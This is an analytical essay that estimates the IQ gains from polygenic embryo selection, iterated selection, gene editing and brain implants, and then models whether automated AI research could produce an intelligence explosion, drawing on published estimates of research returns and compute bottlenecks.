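In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one of the embryos to the womb. Clinics have tested embryos for missing chromosomes and single-gene diseases for more than two decades. Intelligence is harder to test for because it depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate the effect of each variant, then add up the effects of the variants an embryo carries to get its polygenic score. Parents who want a cleverer child can choose the embryo with the highest score.

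The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

gain = Eₙ × σ × r

- Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average.
- σ is the spread of IQ among siblings.
- r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, which is the square root of the share of variance the score explains.

To find Eₙ, take the chance that one embryo's score is x and all the others are lower, multiply by n because any embryo could be the best, and average over x. In symbols, Eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of it below x:

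| Embryos | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eₙ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The IQs of siblings correlate at about 0.5, so half the variance in the population lies within families, and the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Stephen Hsu, 2014) gives a correlation of 0.47 from more than 100,000 pairs, which would make the standard deviation 10.9. The last factor, r, accounts for the score being an imperfect predictor of IQ. An embryo one standard deviation ahead in score will on average be only r standard deviations ahead in IQ.

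If a couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance among siblings, r is √0.1, or 0.32. The gain is then 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.32, or about 5 points.

Adding more embryos soon brings little extra gain. Choosing the best of a thousand would give only 2.1 times the gain from choosing the best of ten. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) puts the ratio lower, at 1.7, because it uses an approximation that is less accurate for large numbers. A better polygenic score is more useful, but it has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

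Ten embryos is also optimistic. A typical round of IVF produces five that doctors can test and use, which lowers the gain in this example to 3.9 points. Older women usually have fewer, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth.

The result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who use a genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ to choose from ten embryos. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence, the child's expected IQ would be about 106, with a 95 per cent range from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

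### How good the scores are

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014):

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

"Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (2014) assumes that the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos is 7.5 points. The standard deviation among siblings is about 10.6 points, so the score used to predict IQ would have to explain half the variance among them (10.6 × √0.5 ≈ 7.5). Nobody had such a score in 2014 or has one now.

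Karavani and colleagues used a real polygenic score, which explained only 4.3 per cent of the variance in intelligence. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated ten embryos for each pair. Selecting the embryo with the highest score gained about 3 IQ points over the average embryo when there were ten to choose from, and about 2.5 when there were five.

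Scores have improved since, but some of their apparent accuracy disappears when they are used to predict differences between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies did not separate the effects of genes from those of growing up in a well-off family or ethnic group. Embryos from one couple have the same family background, so a company has to test its score on siblings.

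Researchers at one company have done this with 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The correlation between their score and a 13-question reasoning test was 0.41 in the general population and 0.36 within families, so most of the effect was real. The within-family figure implies a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos. A short test measures ability badly, and correcting for this gave a correlation of 0.46, which implies 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than the test score. But the company kept its algorithm secret, so nobody outside can check how much variance the score explains, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper for that reason.

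The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people it was built on. It kept 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, which would cut a gain of 5 points to about 3.

The American company Nucleus Genomics makes a similar claim. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's September 2026 model uses about seven million variants and explains about 19 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. Nucleus puts the difference between the best and worst of ten embryos at 14.3 points. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points, which is close to what the formula gives. The claimed gain is therefore consistent with the 19 per cent figure, if that figure is right, but no one has yet measured the IQ of children selected this way.

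| Estimate | Share of sibling variance explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4% | 3 |
| Worked example | 10% | 5 |
| Secret score, as measured | 13% | 5.8 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 7.2 |
| Secret score, corrected | 21% | 7.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% | 11.5 |

Critics doubt that polygenic scores can get much better. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at about 9, assuming that polygenic scores capture every common variant. The latest company figures already exceed the 6-point limit, so either that limit is too low or the companies are too optimistic.

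In September the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy on IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Nucleus is appealing the decision. Choosing embryos by score can raise average IQ and still usually miss the embryo that would have the highest IQ. Karavani and colleagues tested this for height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, although the score explained 24 per cent of the variance in height, more than Nucleus claims for IQ.

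Scientists disagree about whether anyone should sell these tests. Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it.

### Why generations set the pace

If people have children at 25, four generations fit into a century. At 5 IQ points per generation, selection would add about 20 points in that time, or two a decade. That is slower than the Flynn effect, the rise of about three points a decade that Hanson pointed to. Hsu attributes that rise to longer schooling and less deprivation.

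The gains would add up to even 20 points only if both parents in every generation came from selected families, because a selected woman who has children with an unselected man passes on only half of her genetic advantage.

The pace depends much more on the length of a generation than on the number of embryos. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten gives 1.6 times the gain per generation. Shortening a generation from 25 years to six months would make progress fifty times faster.

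Shulman proposed a way to do this in 2009. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a cycle that takes place entirely in the laboratory:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then let an embryo grow into a child.

If each cycle took six months and added 5 points, ten cycles would add 50 points in five years, while ordinary families would need 250 years. For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and much larger effects if it were combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Their summary appears in *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow.

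Step 2 is the main obstacle. In 2016 a Japanese team bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish. The work is much less advanced in humans. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them, but few of the embryos survived six days, and those had the wrong chromosomes. That method also uses up a donated egg each time. Repeated selection needs a reliable supply of healthy eggs and sperm made from the embryos' own cells. Errors that are harmless in one cycle could also build up over ten.

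The cycle also needs embryos from many unrelated couples. A laboratory that started with one couple would soon be crossing close relatives, which brings harmful variants together and leaves fewer genetic differences to select from.

The speed of laboratory selection leaves no chance to correct the predictions between generations. A cattle breeder can measure the milk of each new generation and adjust. In the laboratory, nobody takes an IQ test until the last embryo has grown up, so the score from the first cycle has to remain accurate through all of them. With a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, people's predicted IQs have a standard deviation of only 4.7 points. A gain of 50 points would put a child's predicted IQ more than ten of these standard deviations above average, where no one has ever tested the score.

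### Editing genes

Selection is limited to the variants that parents already carry. Editing could add any variant to an embryo and could in principle make a large change in one generation.

Raising intelligence substantially through gene editing would require many edits, which is a serious difficulty. Hsu estimates that about 40 variants separate people who differ by one standard deviation in intelligence, so each accounts for about 0.4 IQ points. Matching the 5-point gain from choosing among ten embryos would take about 13 successful edits, and adding 90 points would take about 240. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Although he targeted only one gene, the changes he produced were not the ones he intended.

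Gene editing also requires knowing which variants affect the brain, while embryo selection does not. A polygenic score consists largely of markers, which are variants that people tend to inherit together with the ones that affect the brain. An embryo with a marker usually has the causal variant too, so selecting for the marker works. Changing the marker alone would do nothing, so researchers would have to find hundreds of causal variants and change them all accurately without damaging the rest of the genome.

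### Connecting brains to computers

Brain–computer interfaces could avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up, since surgeons can implant them in adults. Existing implants relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and let paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. In 2023 two American teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. This greatly helps people who can't speak, but people who can would still communicate faster by talking.

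Bostrom doubts that brain implants would do much for healthy people. The eyes already supply information faster than people can make sense of it, so a faster connection wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. He also doubts that people could download knowledge directly, because each brain stores knowledge in its own way across huge numbers of neurons.

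A very fast link to an outside memory might help more than Bostrom expects, because people use what they remember much more fluently than what they have to look up. But no implant has yet made a healthy person generally more intelligent. If the linked computer did most of the thinking, the result would depend on AI, and the brain would be the slower part.

### Hsu's extrapolation

The gains so far are far too small to produce a superhuman mind. Hsu, who later co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, argues that there is room for much larger ones:

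1. Intelligence depends on about 10,000 variants, each with a small effect.
2. Their effects approximately add up.
3. By the statistics of adding many small, independent effects, one standard deviation corresponds to about √10,000, or 100, extra favourable variants.
4. John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues thought him quicker than Einstein, might have been six standard deviations above average, with about 600 extra.
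5. A person with all the favourable variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

Even on Hsu's own assumptions, 100 standard deviations is too high, because it leaves out how common the variants are. In a more detailed example, he supposes that a tenth of the 10,000 positions carry an unfavourable variant. An average person then has 1,000 of them, and someone three standard deviations above average has 900. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 gives about 30 standard deviations, which is still 450 IQ points.

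The count of 10,000 is uncertain too. Hsu inferred it from a signal of about 40 variants per standard deviation, but the noise in his data was between 50 and 100. He treats 10,000 mainly as a rough upper limit.

The premise that genetic effects add up has good support within the normal range. The similarity between relatives' IQs rises roughly in proportion to the DNA they share. The correlation is 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for siblings raised together, and only 0.05 for unrelated adopted siblings. Hsu also points out that unfavourable variants tend to be rare because natural selection removes them. Two particular rare variants seldom occur in the same person, so any interaction between them has little effect on the differences we observe.

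But on Hsu's numbers, this evidence comes from people with between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and he extrapolates to someone with none. A straight line could fit the data for everyone alive even if having fewer variants stopped raising intelligence below 700. Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains, which suggests that the gains do stop somewhere.

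Hsu's best reply is a maize experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, in which researchers bred one strain for high oil content and another for low. After more than 100 generations the strains differed by 32 of the original standard deviations, and the high-oil strain's oil content was still rising. The gap grew by about 0.3 standard deviations a generation, almost exactly the equivalent of 5 IQ points. This is good evidence that selection can push a trait far outside its natural range, but the 32 standard deviations combine movement in both directions, and 100 human generations would take 2,500 years.

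Hsu's other example is the chicken. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day. The increase is impressive but close to a limit, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg. Heavy laying also has side effects. Hens draw calcium for the shells from their skeletons, and many break bones.

Selecting for intelligence might itself have harmful effects. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 estimates, warns that higher IQ is genetically correlated with anorexia and autism. The company with the secret score checked 20 psychological traits in American children aged nine and ten and found mostly good associations, including fewer symptoms of ADHD and no increase in autistic traits. These results are fairly reassuring about a gain of 5 or 10 points, but they are little help in predicting the effects of a gain of 100, and the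 children were too young to show many adult illnesses.

It is also unclear what such large numbers would mean, because IQ measures a person's rank in the population. About one person in 30,000 scores 160 or higher, and about one in a billion scores six standard deviations or more above average. Test publishers calibrate their tests on a few thousand people, so they can't measure such ranks directly, and Hsu's figure for von Neumann is a guess. Thirty standard deviations above average corresponds to no rank, because no human population could be large enough to contain such a person.

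The Flynn effect shows that even ordinary gains in intelligence test scores are hard to interpret. The psychologist James Flynn argued that some mental skills improved greatly during the twentieth century while others barely changed. A programme that selected for test scores could likewise produce people who are extraordinary at the tested skills but ordinary at the rest, and they would not meet the definition of superhuman intelligence.

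Hsu's argument is persuasive up to about von Neumann's level, since at least one human brain has worked that well. Some combinations of genetic variants would probably produce better brains than any that have existed, because only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations has ever occurred. No one knows how much better those brains could be.

### Whether biology could do it alone

Suppose that the effects do keep adding up. A family line that starts at the average needs 90 points to reach six standard deviations, Hsu's figure for von Neumann. To be as far above von Neumann as he was above the average, which Hsu believes is possible, it needs 180:

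| Gain per round | Target | Rounds | Years at 25 years a round | Years at six months a round, plus 25 to grow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 18 | 450 | 34 |
| 5 | 180 | 36 | 900 | 43 |
| 7.2 | 90 | 13 | 325 | 32 |
| 7.2 | 180 | 25 | 625 | 38 |
| 11.5 | 90 | 8 | 200 | 29 |
| 11.5 | 180 | 16 | 400 | 33 |

Ordinary embryo selection is too slow to produce superhuman minds in two or three centuries. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's score, it would take 400 years, and every couple in the line of descent would have to select from ten embryos for intelligence alone. If parents also select for health, their children will gain fewer IQ points.

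Repeated embryo selection in the laboratory could produce superhuman intelligence within a century of becoming practical. If it became practical in 2100 and each round added 5 IQ points, people 180 points above average could be adults by 2143, 198 years after ENIAC. Biology could therefore do so within the few centuries claimed, but only if three conditions hold, none of which is close to certain: researchers learn to make eggs and sperm in the laboratory, the genetic score used for selection stays accurate far outside its tested range, and society allows the result.

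Enhanced people could also improve the methods of enhancement, which would be a slow biological intelligence explosion. Laboratory breeding shortens the time between genetic generations, but a child still needs about 25 years to become a geneticist, so only about four groups of researchers a century could each build on the work of the last.

Smaller gains could matter a great deal before then by supplying better researchers. Hsu describes a 1952 study in which the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists and found median scores about four standard deviations above average, an IQ of 160. If a population's average IQ rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would exceed that level. A rise of 20 points would multiply their number by about 120, or by about thirteen if only a tenth of families took part and gained 20 points. These multiples assume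 a bell curve that is accurate at the extremes, and Hsu says that high ability is necessary but not sufficient for scientific success. Even so, the effect on research could be much larger than the change in the average suggests.

Such researchers might then build human-level AI sooner. MIRI considered this possibility in 2013 and could not decide whether it would be good. Smarter people might be wiser about making AI safe, but they might also speed up AI development more than safety work.

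On Earth they will probably come too late to change the first interval much. A child from an embryo selected in 2026 will start a research career around 2051, more than twenty years after Demis Hassabis expects AGI.

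## Whether automated research would accelerate itself

The second interval begins with human-level AI, which can also do AI research. I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting it to be short in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
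3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good starts from a machine that is already superhuman, so his argument covers only what follows the second interval. To cover the interval itself, it must start from human-level machines. These would have no better ideas than human researchers, but there could be far more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many OpenAI could run on its present hardware. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems produce about 500,000 tokens in doing a working day's worth of research. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers,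 or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that human-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

Good's conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design one twice as good, the second takes two years to do the same, the third takes four, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, so all of Good's premises are true, but ten doublings take 1,023 years and progress keeps slowing. Good needs a further premise, that each gain in ability makes the next come at least as fast, and an explosion requires it to come faster. Chalmers's proportionality thesis doesn't supply that premise, because it concerns the size of each gain, not how long it takes.

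*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out Good's word "unquestionably" because, in its models, machines that design better machines may not produce an intelligence explosion if good ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of an essential input.

### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to describe both effects. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

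dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If this year's systems need a third of the computation that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research effort, counted in human researchers or in machines that do the same work.
- λ measures how progress responds to more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
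- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of software quality, A, halves by the time A doubles. Restoring it takes twice as many researchers. More generally, the growth rate stays constant only if E^λ, where E is research effort, rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

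When people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A:

1. On fixed hardware, software that needs half as much computation lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant.
2. Replacing E with kA makes the growth rate (kA)^λ / A^β, which equals k^λ A^(λ−β).
3. This rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which means that r is above 1.

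If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but the growth rate falls. If r is above 1, growth is singular, with each doubling taking less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's series.

The first step is exact only if A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. If a company instead uses better software to train a more capable system, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they admit is questionable. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He considers this a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Still, this kind of acceleration could happen without producing a mind of higher quality than the best human minds.

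### Ideas that get harder to find

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Improving crop yields and developing new medicines also took increasing research effort. Across the American economy, research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster.

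In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom assume rates of growth that they have not adequately supported. One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas are becoming harder to find.

Bloom and his colleagues found that ideas got harder to find both in chipmaking and in the whole economy, but their figures put r above 1 for chips and below 1 for the economy. Over the roughly four decades they studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. For the whole economy, productivity doubled about twice while research effort doubled more than four times, so r is less than a half.

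But the figure for chips is too favourable to an explosion. As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. An AI system that improves its own software on fixed hardware adds researchers but no equipment, so its r should be lower. Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion have to support the growth they assume, which requires estimates of r for AI itself.

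### Estimates from AI research

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, they counted published papers as a measure of research effort and compared the count with earlier estimates of how fast AI software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

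Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several published estimates and adds a new one. The ranges for the first three rows below are 90 per cent intervals, and the others are 95 per cent intervals:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
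| Reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess, Erdil and others | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cost of running AI systems, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and it depends on a count of papers about language, which is a poor measure of effort. The count leaves out some of the research that improved language models. For example, nearly every modern language model uses "residual connections", which let information skip some layers of the network, and that idea was heavily inspired by work in computer vision. The measure of progress is also poor, because Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume that progress was constant.

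Ho and Whitfill also estimated r a second way, from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's computing doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while the efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times. They guess that computing takes two-thirds of the research budget. With that weighting, research inputs doubled about 1.7 times a year, so r is 0.96. This method is biased too, because OpenAI benefits from academic research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth in inputs and raise r.

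Tadepalli's estimate is better suited to the equation because it uses how efficiently AI systems run, which affects the size of an automated workforce. Earlier estimates used how efficiently companies can train them. He estimates that running efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. His data on running efficiency covered only a short period and a small set of freely downloadable models, so he combined them with three estimates of training efficiency. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by up to a factor of ten.

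### Seventeen months or twenty years

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is 1.39. The calculation then goes:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long.
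3. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the series continued, progress would become infinite less than two months later, so some limit must take over before then.

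The result is very different if r is lower. The table below repeats the calculation with β still at 1.01 and the first doubling still at 4.5 months. Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold, and eighteen improve it about 260,000-fold:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings | Time for eighteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
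| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times faster | 19 months |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years | unchanged | 6.8 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | 6.3 years | 28% of the first | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 142% | 20 years | 4% of the first | 490 years |

An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but the second interval could still be short. Even if r is 0.5, software doubles nine times within twenty years, a 512-fold improvement. Superhuman intelligence would arrive within a generation of human-level AI if it needs no more than that, but would take nearly five centuries if it needs eighteen doublings. Nobody knows how many it needs. The table also holds hardware fixed, and a civilisation that kept building computers would get there sooner.

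The starting pace is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's speed, although a company that went from thousands of researchers to millions would presumably speed up at once. The equation does not help estimate this jump. With a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers immediately makes progress 16,000 times faster. Ho and Whitfill consider such results implausible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They add that economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year.

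### Why the estimates may be too high

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious in itself, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Theory usually limits λ to 1, and Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the data still give a reasonable estimate of the ratio r, even though the data can't determine λ and β separately.

How much this matters depends on whether β or r is held fixed. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, then r is 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. If r stays at 1.39, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months. Holding r fixed fits Ho and Whitfill's view that the ratio is the better-measured quantity, but if β is held fixed instead, a small change in λ is enough to remove the acceleration.

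Growing hardware is a more serious problem. All the estimates for language models come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the hardware. The transformer, for example, would have saved far less computation if hardware had stopped growing.

OpenAI's staff doubled 1.2 times a year while efficiency doubled 1.6 times, so by a rough calculation r is 1.3 if researchers produced all the efficiency gains. This bias would bring r to just under 1 if a quarter of the gains depended on growing hardware. That share seems quite possible if many methods depend on scale as much as the transformer does.

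The estimates could also be too low. Most cover only pretraining, so they miss gains from later training and from better tools. The equation also treats a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation is right, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. If no crowd could, greater ability is more valuable than greater numbers, and r is higher than the estimates.

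But changing what A measures could also lower r. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If research effort doubles and efficiency quadruples while intelligence improves by only a few per cent, then r is 2 for efficiency and far below 1 for intelligence. There is no agreed unit of intelligence with which to settle the matter.

### Computing power for experiments

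AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had 20 million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Researchers and computing power can partly replace each other, because careful researchers can design fewer and better experiments. But if most ideas need a large test run, adding researchers helps little without adding chips.

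Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion is different in each case:

- If researchers can easily replace computing power, the condition is the familiar one, with λ greater than β.
- In an intermediate case, λ shrinks in proportion to the share of the research budget that goes to researchers.
- If researchers can't easily replace it, the hardware sets a ceiling on useful effort. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

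Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI. The intermediate case also makes an explosion less likely. If researchers get one-third of the budget, as Ho and Whitfill assume, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value, and even the figure for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63.

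To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu examined data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by shifting their spending heavily towards computing. For each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, research computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. Any figure above 1 means computing and researchers can easily replace each other, so this result allows for an explosion.

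Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models of the day. Those models were growing so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This gave an estimate of −0.1. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

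The contradiction is hard to resolve with Whitfill and Wu's 27 yearly records. They estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's results, but they could be invalid if the ratio changed over time.

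More efficient software doesn't by itself end the shortage of computation for experiments. If a new method halves the computation that an experiment needs, it also lets the company train a more advanced model on the same hardware, and experiments near that new frontier need more computation. A fixed amount of hardware therefore still allows the same number of near-frontier experiments. Researchers could reduce the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, they could run a thousand times as many, but that would be a one-time gain. The shortage would end only if AI systems kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

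Hardware could also limit progress at a very high level. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which researchers and computing replace each other only moderately well. Economists describe such cases with a number ρ, which is negative when each input limits what the other can achieve. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers on today's hardware would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Much of the speed-up disappears if ρ is lower. Giving the two inputs equal weight makes the ceiling 2^(−1/ρ):

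| ρ | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed-up | 32-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |

At a 30-fold speed-up, a decade of progress would take four months. So even if the compute objection is correct about the explosion, the second interval could still be very short, unless the true value is close to Whitfill and Wu's second result.

### Tasks that stay with people

The equation for full automation also assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that it does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If more AI work cannot make up for the human part, research becomes only ten times faster. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on how many of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything else back.

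People may keep doing some tasks for a long time, but this needn't prevent an explosion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which research in each sector helps research in the others, and found that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over tasks fast enough. If 90 per cent automation limits the speed-up to tenfold, 99 per cent limits it to a hundredfold, so the limit rises as the human share shrinks.

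Their model also includes a version of the economic feedback loop from Davidson's 2021 report, in which extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that began with software research fully automated and other sectors 5 per cent automated, output became infinite within six years. Such a loop would help to overcome the shortage of computing power, since companies could buy more chips, although building factories and data centres takes years. Because of its starting point, the simulation does not show how long the last human tasks in software research would remain.

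Tadepalli has tried to measure whether automation is fast enough. His model splits the single condition on r into two. The cost of running AI systems must fall fast enough, a condition he put at 1.07, and the share of research that only people can do must shrink fast enough. He shows that neither can make up for the other. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that only people can do still limit research, and if AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same workforce over more of them.

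For the second condition he used METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He attributed 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to hardware. He also assumed that more work on automated tasks can partly make up for less work on human ones. With his values, 90 per cent automation limits the speed-up to about 370-fold, compared with tenfold if no such substitution were possible. The resulting ratio is 3.45, far above the required 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

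Tadepalli then drew all of his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| AI takes over tasks fast enough but doesn't get cheaper fast enough | 37% |
| AI gets cheaper fast enough but doesn't take over tasks fast enough | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

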